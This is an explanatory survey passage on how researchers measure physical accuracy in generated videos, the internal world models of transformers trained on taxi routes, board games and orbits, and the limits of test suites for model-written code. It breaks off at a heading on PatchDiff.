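These studies all treat human judgment as the correct answer, but people often disagree. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), human raters ordered 56.6% of 917 video pairs the same way, while a judge model with simple instructions matched the human order on 43.4%. Both figures count ties, which makes agreement harder than in PhyGround. Some of the judge's apparent error may therefore reflect human disagreement about the right answer.

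Agreement can be much higher when the questions are more specific. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), annotators gave separate scores for objects, actions and physics, as well as an overall score. Their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But that figure covers all four scores, and people usually agree more easily on whether a video contains a dog than on whether the dog lands realistically.

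People can all agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same mistaken idea. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, but the ball travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways after it leaves the tube.

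People may judge motion better in video than in drawings. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of Natural and Anomalous Trajectories in the Presence and Absence of Motion*, found that people were better at recognising a ball's correct path when they saw the ball move. A viewer who would draw the wrong path may still notice the error in a generated video. This is some reason to trust viewers' judgments of simple, familiar motion, but there is less reason to trust them on events that depend on several quantities at once, such as collisions.

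An example from PhyGround suggests that raters can accept a collision that breaks the laws of physics. The prompt describes a steel ball rolling into another and both stopping. Raters gave the clip an average of 4.7 for the collision and 4.3 for momentum. But if the second ball was at rest, the first ball's momentum can't vanish on impact. With two equal steel balls, the second should roll away at nearly the first ball's original speed. Friction would stop them only gradually.

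Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the clip 1 on both criteria. Its stated reasons were conservation of momentum and an unrealistic transformation in the clip. Lin and colleagues present these low scores as a mistake because they differ from people's scores, but the reason about momentum seems sound.

The prompt may have contributed to the raters' mistake. A prompt that states the expected outcome helps annotators notice when an event is missing, but if that outcome is physically wrong, a video that follows it can look correct. A judge trained on such ratings can learn the same error. PhyJudge-9B, whose training data included clips from the model that generated this video, gave the collision a 5.

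## Can physical errors in video be measured without asking a judge?

PhyGround's raters and a judge model trained on such ratings both accepted an impossible collision. Measuring the motion directly avoids relying on anyone's sense of what looks right. A program can compare a generated video with a recording of the same event, or track the objects and test whether their motion obeys a physical law.

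### Comparing a video with a recording

Physics-IQ, a benchmark from January 2025, uses recordings of 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) describe running each experiment twice in front of three fixed cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos.

A video model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It then generates the next five seconds. In one scene, a rubber duck sits in the middle of a row of dominoes, and the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second. In a correct continuation, the dominoes beyond the duck stay standing.

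A program marks where things move in each video and calculates four measures. Three use *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area where both videos show motion divided by the area where at least one does.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Spatial IoU | Where anything moved at any time |
| Spatiotemporal IoU | Where things moved, frame by frame |
| Weighted spatial IoU | Where things moved, and how much |
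| Mean squared error | The values of matching pixels |

Suppose a real ball crosses ten squares, one per frame, and a generated ball takes the same route but starts one frame late. After ten frames the generated ball has crossed nine of the ten squares, so the spatial IoU is 0.9. But the two balls are never in the same square at the same time, so the spatiotemporal IoU is 0.

Motamed and colleagues combined the measures into a single score, scaled so that a second real take of the same experiment gets 100. They tested six models, two of them in two versions. The best, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given three seconds of video. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0.

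They also measured visual realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asking which was generated. It was right 86.9% of the time for one version of Lumiere but only 55.6% for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure, but it had the worst physics score. In a video by another model, Runway Gen 3, each frame looks fine, but when someone lowers a burning match into water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches light.

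Across the eight systems, realism and physics correlated at −0.46, which was not statistically significant. Eight systems are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and without Sora the correlation would be about +0.2. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots, which broke the instructions but was not a physical error. Still, the result shows that realistic videos can have poor physics.

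### Other valid futures

A generated video can differ from the recording and still be physically possible. For example, a splash might send drops to the left instead of the right. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Physics-IQ Verified* that comparing videos with one recording can therefore cause false rejections.

The second takes partly address this objection by showing how much real events vary. Two takes of the same experiment had an average spatial IoU of 0.678 and a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.535, and the score treats that much overlap as perfect. VideoPoet reached only 0.204 and 0.164, so ordinary variation explains little of its shortfall. Motamed and colleagues also asked participants to choose the more plausible of a real and a generated video. Participants chose the generated one in 3 of 200 comparisons, which would be surprising if most of the generated videos showed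 equally valid futures.

However, both takes start under the same conditions, and a single image may not show them. In one scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original description didn't give the ball's speed, so a video in which the ball stops before reaching the duck could be correct. Giving the model three seconds of video reduces this ambiguity when the motion has already begun.

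Rädsch and colleagues found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and 59 contained motion that had nothing to do with the experiment. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant motion, and compared each generated video with the variation in its own experiment:

score on an IoU measure = overlap with the recording ÷ overlap between the two real takes

The score can't exceed 1. If the real takes overlap by 0.5 and the generated video overlaps the recording by 0.25, the video scores 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. For pixel error, where lower is better, the ratio is inverted. The final score is the average of all four scores.

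These changes altered the ranking of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Better descriptions alone doubled Sora 2's score on the original scale, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera motion.

### The newest Physics-IQ scores

The best score on the original scale had reached 62.6 by June 2026. Scores on the verified scale can't be compared with those on the original because the formula, descriptions and reference recordings all changed. Of the six models Rädsch and colleagues tested, Grok Imagine Video scored highest, with 34.8 from a single image. In July, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4 for LingBot-Video. The table gives later results from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) and *Get the Next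 Moment Right* (2026).

| System | Reported in | From one image | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrucPhysVideo | September 2026 | 45.5 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Super | October 2026 | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with Physical Registry | October 2026 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | November 2026 | 36.4 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax H3 with STEP | November 2026 | 38.4 | 47.4 |

Physical Registry gives the video model an internal forecast of upcoming motion, and the system then picks one of ten candidate videos. STEP has GPT-6 Astra plan one event at a time, checks whether the event happened, and tries again if it didn't. Without STEP, MiniMax H3 continued a video of a potato sinking into liquid by making the potato float up and vanish while a second one appeared above the glass.

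Even the best system scores only about half as high as a second real take. Small differences between systems mean little, since plain MiniMax H3 scores 37.7 from three seconds of video in the October paper and 42.9 in the November paper. Choosing among four finished videos also raises scores, by about 5 points on the original scale in *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026).

A model can also raise its score by learning how these particular experiments turn out, because the recordings are public. One test in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* trained the small model Cosmos v2.5 on the centre camera's videos, then had it continue the same scenes from the left and right cameras. With ordinary training, it scored 41.3 when given an image, compared with about 31 for the original model on all three views. Adding the registry raised the score to 51.2, higher than any image-based result in the table,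 but the model had already seen each experiment from another angle.

### Testing motion against a law

A video can be tested against a physical law even if it doesn't match a recording. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) introduces Morpheus, which tracks objects in generated videos of simple experiments. According to *PhySimCode* (2026), Morpheus produces two scores. One uses a neural network to test how well the tracked path fits the equations of motion, and the other tests whether total energy and momentum are conserved. Morpheus needs an object with a clear path, so it is poorly suited to splashes or spreading liquids.

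Physical laws usually involve metres and seconds, but a video contains only pixels and frames. If an object falls a distance d from rest in time t, its acceleration is 2d/t². Suppose a generated ball falls 300 pixels in 12 frames. If 240 pixels represent a metre and the video runs at 24 frames per second, the ball falls 1.25 metres in 0.5 seconds, so its acceleration is 10 metres per second squared, close to the true value of 9.8.

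The acceleration is 8 m/s² if 300 pixels represent a metre, and 4.4 m/s² if the scale is still 240 pixels to a metre but the video should run at 16 frames per second. Nobody can measure the ball or check the camera, because neither exists. The same video can therefore pass or fail depending on the scale and frame rate the evaluator assumes.

*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) lists Morpheus and PISA, which uses falling objects, among the benchmarks that need absolute measurements. Its own benchmark, published in September 2026, avoids this need by comparing two objects in the same video.

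### Two blocks on identical slopes

In one of Principia's experiments, two blocks of different mass slide down identical slopes from the same height. Let m be a block's mass, θ the angle of the slope, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force of mg sin θ and presses it against the surface with a force of mg cos θ. Friction resists the sliding with μ times the pressing force, so Newton's second law gives

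ma = mg sin θ − μmg cos θ

Dividing by m gives the acceleration:

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

The mass cancels out, so both blocks have the same acceleration a. A block that starts from rest on a slope of length L reaches the bottom after √(2L/a) seconds, so both blocks must arrive at the same time. Changing the frame rate multiplies both times by the same number, so they stay equal. The test also doesn't require knowing how many metres a pixel represents.

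Suppose the blocks in a generated video slide down 1-metre slopes tilted at 30 degrees and reach the bottom after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Their motion fits friction coefficients of 0.34 and 0.47, respectively. Both values are believable for wood, so a viewer who saw only one block would have no reason to object. But the slopes have the same surface, so the two values can't both be right.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues turn the mismatch into a score, where F₁ and F₂ are the two quantities that should be equal:

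S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| ÷ (|F₁| + |F₂|)

For the two blocks, S = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. If the video ran at half speed, the times would be 2.0 and 3.0 seconds, and S would still be 0.8.

The same approach covers eight phenomena. Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave six video models a text prompt and the first frame of a real recording, with the experimenter and release equipment edited out. They then tracked the objects with SAM 3, a program that finds and follows objects in video.

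| Phenomenon | What differs between the objects | What must hold | Best model's score | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Drop height | Heights are proportional to the square of the fall times | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Bouncing | Drop height | Both balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop height | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Friction | Mass | Both blocks arrive together | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Rolling | Solid or hollow cylinder | Arrival times have a fixed ratio, and the solid one arrives first | 0.78 | 0.94 |
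| Pendulum | Length | Periods are proportional to the square root of length | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spring | Mass | Stretch is proportional to mass | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Projectile | Launch height | The ball from higher up lands farther away | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Momentum | Release height of the ball, or mass of the block it hits | The ball from higher up pushes its block farther, or the lighter block moves farther | 0.07 | 1.00 |

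For the last two, the score is the share of scenes with the right order. No model was best at everything. For example, Google's Omni led on friction, rolling and pendulums, while Veo 3.1 led on springs and projectiles.

### What the overall scores mean

The overall score is the plain average of the scores for the eight phenomena. Wan2.2-14B scored highest at 0.419, followed by Omni at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. Cosmos-2.5-2B scored lowest at 0.148. The larger Wan and Cosmos models beat the smaller ones overall, although each did worse on at least one phenomenon.

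All six models scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark that measures qualities such as smooth motion, lack of flicker and whether a subject keeps its appearance. A model can therefore score well on VBench and still have poor physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues go further and call visual quality and physical accuracy nearly unrelated, but their six VBench scores are too close together to show whether a model with much better visuals would also have better physics.

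S is generous. A video still scores 0.5 when one block takes three times as long as the other, so a Principia score of 0.419 doesn't mean that 42% of the videos obeyed physics. Even if the two arrival times were unrelated, with each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5 seconds, S would average about 0.61.

Many of the models' averages are lower than that, probably because the benchmark gives a score of 0 to videos that fail a basic check. The check requires about 90% of each object's visible movements to go in the expected direction, such as down the slope. Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe videos that fail as filtered out, but they include the zeros in the average.

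If half of a model's videos fail the check and count as zero, and the rest score 0.8, the model averages 0.4. Leaving out the failed videos would raise its average to 0.8. Another model could also average 0.4 by passing every check but badly breaking the relation between the objects each time. The first model often fails to make objects slide or fall at all, while the second gets the basic motion right.

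The reported scores look more like the first case. Veo 3.1 averaged 0.387 on friction with a standard deviation of 0.400, a wide spread for a score between 0 and 1, which suggests a mixture of zeros and high scores. The momentum scores also suggest many zeros, since the best model scored 0.07 and a model that got the order right by chance would score about 0.5.

The projectile and momentum tests pull the overall scores down considerably. Without them, Wan2.2-14B would average about 0.52 and Omni about 0.51.

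High scores can also be misleading. A model that made both objects move identically would score 1 on friction and about 0.93 on rolling, even though it ignored the difference between a solid and a hollow cylinder. Friction and rolling were the two highest-scoring phenomena for both Omni and Wan2.2-14B. In one of Wan2.2-14B's videos, the solid and hollow cylinders roll about the same distance. In another, two springs carrying different masses wrongly stretch by similar amounts. Equal arrival times on the slopes may therefore result from the model giving both objects the same motion rather than from any understanding of friction.

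### Can judge models see the mismatch?

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could detect broken relations. Generated videos with wrong physics often contain visual glitches that would reveal the error, so the researchers used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator to render clean videos that break a chosen law. In one, a long pendulum swings faster than a short one. In another, a hollow cylinder reaches the bottom of a slope before a solid one. The models had to pass or fail each of these videos, along with physically correct ones.

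The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Qwen models were right between 50% and 55% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did well on springs (90%) and friction (84%) but got only 47% on rolling cylinders. The prompts named the motion to check without stating the relation that must hold, so a judge might do better if the prompt stated it. The results also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

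### What these measurements miss

Principia works only with carefully staged scenes. Thozhiyoor and colleagues recorded about 750 videos and kept 401, because a slightly late release or a small sideways push can make real motion appear to violate a physical law. They then changed the backgrounds and lighting in some of the first frames to make 529 test scenes. The real recordings score between 0.88 and 1.00, so staging and tracking errors are small when the objects are real. Tracking is harder in generated videos, where a ball may change shape or an extra one may appear. Principia does not automatically separate such failures from wrong physics.

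Camera motion can also affect the projectile test. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues added a 10% sideways pan to real recordings, the projectile score fell from 1.00 to 0.42, while the other scores barely changed.

Principia covers eight phenomena, all involving simple mechanical motion, so it doesn't include fire, cloth or crowds. Physics-IQ includes liquids and heat, but it needs a recording of every scene. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* measures physical relations beyond mechanics without reference videos, and the best of the eight models it tested scored 57.76 out of 100. Its measurements agreed with human rankings more closely than a judge model's direct answers did.

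Comparing two objects also misses errors that they share. If both blocks slide down at the same constant speed, they arrive together and S is 1, although blocks released from rest on these slopes should speed up. If gravity is a tenth as strong as it should be, two falling balls can still have the right ratio of fall times. The comparison with a recording could catch both errors, because the generated objects would be in different positions from the recorded ones at the same point in time.

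## Can outputs look valid when the model behind them has the wrong structure?

Principia finds errors by comparing two objects in one video. Some errors appear only when someone compares several outputs from the same model, or changes the conditions and checks again.

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the structure of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. The only rule is that nobody may choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game so far, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

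### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Their main experiment used the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They generated routes between these points on a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

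Nearly 100% of each model's top-ranked turns were legal. On new trips, 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the routes were consistent with each other. Two routes to the same junction must allow the same continuations. If two routes end at different junctions, some continuation must be possible after one but not the other.

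Suppose a town has four junctions at the corners of a square, with two-way streets along every side except the top.

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A (top left) | South to C |
| B (top right) | South to D |
| C (bottom left) | North to A, east to D |
| D (bottom right) | North to B, west to C |

Going south and then east from A leads to junction D, as does going south from B. North and west are both legal moves from D. Suppose a model always continues north after the first route and west after the second. Every move is legal, so neither route contains an error on its own, but together they imply a map in which the routes end at two different junctions instead of both ending at D.

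South is the only legal move from either junction A or junction B, so a model that confuses them still gets the next move right. The mistake shows up one move later, because "south, east" is possible from A but not from B.

In the table, the same-junction score is the share of pairs of routes to the same junction for which a model allowed the same continuations after both routes. The different-junction score is the share of real differences between junctions that the model reproduced. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The last four columns show how many routes stayed valid when the researchers randomly replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones.

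| Training routes | Same junction | Different junctions | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns puts at least one detour into roughly a third of these routes. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

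Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes for 6,400 trips. Their method added a false street only when a route could not fit the real map. The result still had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

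### Is the map inside the model wrong?

A failed consistency test doesn't show why the model failed. In the four-junction town, a model that had learned never to turn back would go north after reaching D from C and west after reaching it from B. It would fail the same-junction test even if its map were perfect.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of junctions, they could read the taxi's position from the model's internal activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited that position, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials at 94% of the junctions they could test, so it uses this information.

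The model's main problem was keeping track of the taxi's location. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, but the trips used to draw the map had a median distance of 32. When the taxi was late in a ride but still far from its destination, the model's internal signal for the current junction weakened, and signals for other junctions could interfere with it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the same-junction score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The incoherent map drawn from the routes therefore poorly represented the map inside this model.

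Junctions with the same legal moves had similar internal signals. If the model mistook one junction for another, its next move was often still legal, as with A and B. A legal move gives the model a chance to recover, but it also hides the mistake from anyone who checks only whether moves are legal.

In the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% and 17.1% of junctions to the same standard, so the original criticism holds up better for those models. The researchers consider training data the most important influence on the internal map.

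Changing the training objective can help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a transformer that also learns to predict its own next internal state. Its routes imply a map closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of equal size and could read 94.8% of street connections from the one trained with this objective, compared with 81.9% from the other. Success on a severe detour test rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

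### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict the right path by a method that does not carry over to other questions. Newton's law gives a planet's next position from its last two. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, G the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass and Δt a short time step, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM × Δt² × r(t) ÷ |r(t)|³

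The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. For a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, if the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), the formula gives the next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

Another method uses Kepler's laws to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it. For a planet orbiting alone, both methods give the same path. But the ellipse alone doesn't describe the forces on the planet, and it would give the wrong path if another star came close.

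In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions on new sequences. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, reasoning that a model built around Newton's laws should learn this easily.

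The model's answers did not follow the true law of gravity, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's answers, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

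*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the transformer represented space. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear readout from the model's representations of the bins explained only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates. A model without accurate distances is unlikely to learn an inverse-square law.

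Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The transformer fitted ellipses when it was given a long history of positions. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. The 2025 failure was therefore not due to a general limit of transformers. But the successful design relied on the researchers' assumption that the recent past is enough to determine what happens next, and they tested it on idealised orbits around a fixed sun.

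### Familiar and unfamiliar motion

Outsiders rarely know which scenes a commercial video model was trained on. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own models on simulated videos of a ball moving steadily, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds.

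For steady motion, the largest model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was nearly perfect, since measuring the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error rose to 0.427. Errors were also at least about ten times larger for unfamiliar collisions and falls, and using a hundred times more training videos did not reliably reduce these errors.

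In another collision experiment, Kang and colleagues left certain combinations of starting speeds out of the training data. The model did well on missing combinations that lay between those it had trained on, but made large errors on combinations that lay beyond them.

To find out which features the models matched on, the researchers trained one on videos of red balls and blue squares moving steadily, then started new videos with blue balls or red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the object's colour and changed its shape to match the training videos. Similar tests with other pairs of features showed that colour was the most likely to stay fixed, followed by size, speed and then shape. The tests used steady motion, so this ranking may not apply to collisions.

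More varied training data helped with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes from four of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations. After their model was trained on 6 of them, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. After training on 60, the figure was 10%. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. For combinations seen in training, the figures were 3% and 2%, so testing only those would have missed nearly all of the difference between the two models.

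The experiment used small research models from 2024, with at most 456 million parameters, so its error rates are weak evidence about today's video models. It still shows that a model can do almost perfectly on familiar motion without having learned a general law.

### Changing one cause

An *intervention test* changes one cause, then checks that its effects change and that unrelated parts of the scene do not. Suppose a row of dominoes knocks a ball off a table while a fan turns in the background. If someone removes a domino from the middle and leaves a wide gap, the dominoes before the gap should still fall, those after it should stay standing, and the ball should stay on the table. The fan should keep turning.

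Both halves of the test are necessary. A video model that ignores the missing domino keeps the fan unchanged but still shows the ball falling, and one that generates a new scene may show the ball staying on the table by chance. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same requirements for pairs of videos that diverge at one chosen point.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes 319 pairs of prompts for real driving and robot-arm scenes. The prompts in a pair differ in one detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard, and neither gives the outcome. Nine video models generated a video from each prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each video alone and then the pair. Gemini agreed with human labels on 82.3% of decisions, about as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%).

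Grok Imagine had the best average score on the paired checks, 51.7%, followed by Veo 3.1 with 50.9%. Seedance 2.0 ranked first when the judge scored videos separately but third on pairs, with 41.8%. The models did better when the change was easy to see. Pairs that varied force or speed showed the right difference in outcome 40.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for pairs that varied surface friction.

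Cai and colleagues emphasise failures that nobody could find by watching the videos separately, but these seem to be rare. In 314 pairs, both videos passed every separate check, and only about 26 of those pairs (8.3%) had the wrong outcome. Across all nine models, roughly 2,150 of the 2,871 pairs had the wrong outcome. In nearly all of them, at least one video had a fault visible on its own, such as not showing the requested action.

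A newer experiment computes its intervention scores without a judge. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 simulated scenes in which one event leads to another. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, then reran the simulation to find out what should happen. They tested nine open video models on 225 pairs, using motion-overlap measures like those in Physics-IQ.

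Even the best models scored only about 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, for overlap with the motion that should have stayed the same. Scores for the motion that should have changed were also low. In some pairs the two videos were almost identical, and in others they differed in the wrong way.

Low scores here are only partly evidence of how well the models handle cause and effect, because the models already struggled with the original scenes, and a model that gets the original motion wrong can hardly preserve it after an intervention. On average, their motion overlapped the simulated motion by 0.194 when timing was ignored and by 0.043 when it was included. Li and colleagues also examined 90 videos for the first thing that went wrong. Of these first failures, 84.4% were an inconsistent scene or a missing event, and only 15.6% concerned how one event led to another, in what order, or with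 what result.

### Evidence from board games

Board games offer a cleaner test because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activations, and it could recover the positions of the pieces on the board.

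A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model used it, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the predicted moves changed to fit. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model records each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white, and that a simple linear probe can read this record. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout.

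Vafa and colleagues (2024) ran their consistency tests on two Othello models. The model trained on artificially generated games did well and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while the model trained on championship games did badly on both the tests and the detours. As with the taxi routes, the games generated without a strategy covered more of the possible positions, and the model trained on them learned more structure.

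Results from chess models complicate this conclusion. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games. The models trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. An attacking program then played against each model, choosing the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The table shows how often it succeeded against two models trained with ordinary next-token prediction.

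| Training games | Start of the game | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | From the training data | 97% |
| 16 million human games | From the training data | 39% |
| 16 million human games | 20 random moves | 67% |
| 16 million human games | 60 random moves | 86% |

If a model made legal moves 99.75% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 17% of games in which it moved 75 times. The attacks succeeded far more often than that. The model trained on human games looked fairly reliable until games began with unfamiliar moves, and even then it was more reliable than the model trained on random games. So random training data does not always produce the more reliable model, although there were also more human games than random ones.

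Balogh and Jelasity also found little sign that most of their models used the board that a probe could recover. In one type of attack on the models with the most training data, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the recovered board, so the models made these mistakes even though they contained the information needed to avoid them. However, Balogh and Jelasity probed only the final layer. Beckmann and colleagues found the clearest signal for the taxi's position in a middle layer, so probing other layers might give a different result.

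### When partial structure is enough

An incomplete internal structure may be good enough for a particular use. Vafa and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong in places, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Such errors don't matter for choosing a legal move, but they can matter for working out who has more pieces.

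Complete structure may also be too strict a requirement. Balogh and Jelasity distinguish a *sound* model, which produces only valid sequences, from a *complete* one, which can produce all of them. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implies that no method can be guaranteed to learn a model with both properties from examples alone, even for fairly simple formal languages. A sequence missing from the examples might be forbidden or might just not have come up. Soundness alone is possible in theory, and it is enough for a user who needs only one valid route.

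Without detours, 99% of the routes from the taxi model trained on shortest routes were valid, but only 8% were valid with random detours at 10% of turns.

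## What can be wrong with code that passes its tests?

A program can also work under the conditions someone checked and fail under others. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected one, so it samples only part of the program's behaviour, usually a tiny part. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

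### A missing cent

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that splits a bill as evenly as possible in whole cents. The model writes this Python code, in which `//` divides and drops any remainder:

```python
def split(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

A programmer tests a function that splits a sum of money equally among people. It returns 250 cents each for 1,000 cents and 4 people, 300 each for 900 cents and 3 people, and 500 for 500 cents and 1 person. All three answers are right, and each test runs every line of the function. But for 1,000 cents and 3 people, the function returns 333 each, which adds up to only 999. The tests missed the error because every total in them divides evenly.

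A *property-based test* checks an invariant on many automatically generated inputs. Here, the invariant is that the shares add up to the total, which can be checked without working out the correct shares in advance. If the test picks a random total and between 1 and 10 people, about 71% of its inputs expose the error, so ten inputs would almost certainly reveal it.

A *differential test* runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. Suppose the programmer has an older, trusted program that hands out leftover cents starting with the first person. It returns 334, 333 and 333, which differs from the model's answer and exposes the error.

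Each method can also give a wrong verdict, as other possible answers for 1,000 cents and 3 people show.

| Answer | Adds up to 1,000 | Shares within a cent of each other | Matches the older program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333, 333, 333 | No | Yes | No |
| 1000, 0, 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 333, 333, 334 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 334, 333, 333 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test that checks only the sum would accept 1000, 0, 0, which makes one person pay for everybody. The comparison would reject 333, 333, 334, although the programmer never said who should pay the extra cent.

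### From short functions to whole projects

Weak tests were a problem before language models wrote code. Older repair tools generated patches (changes to a program's code) and kept those that passed the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites a 2015 study that checked 84 such patches by hand and found only 11 correct. In another study from that year, most of the patches that passed only deleted the feature in question.

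EvalPlus, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, addressed the problem for short functions written by language models. It added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming problems. A language model writes extra inputs, and a program then alters them while keeping their types, so a list of numbers stays a list of numbers.

SWE-bench uses larger tasks. In each one, a model receives an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others should pass both before and after. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after software engineers screened out tasks they considered unfair.

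### How PatchDiff finds wrong patches

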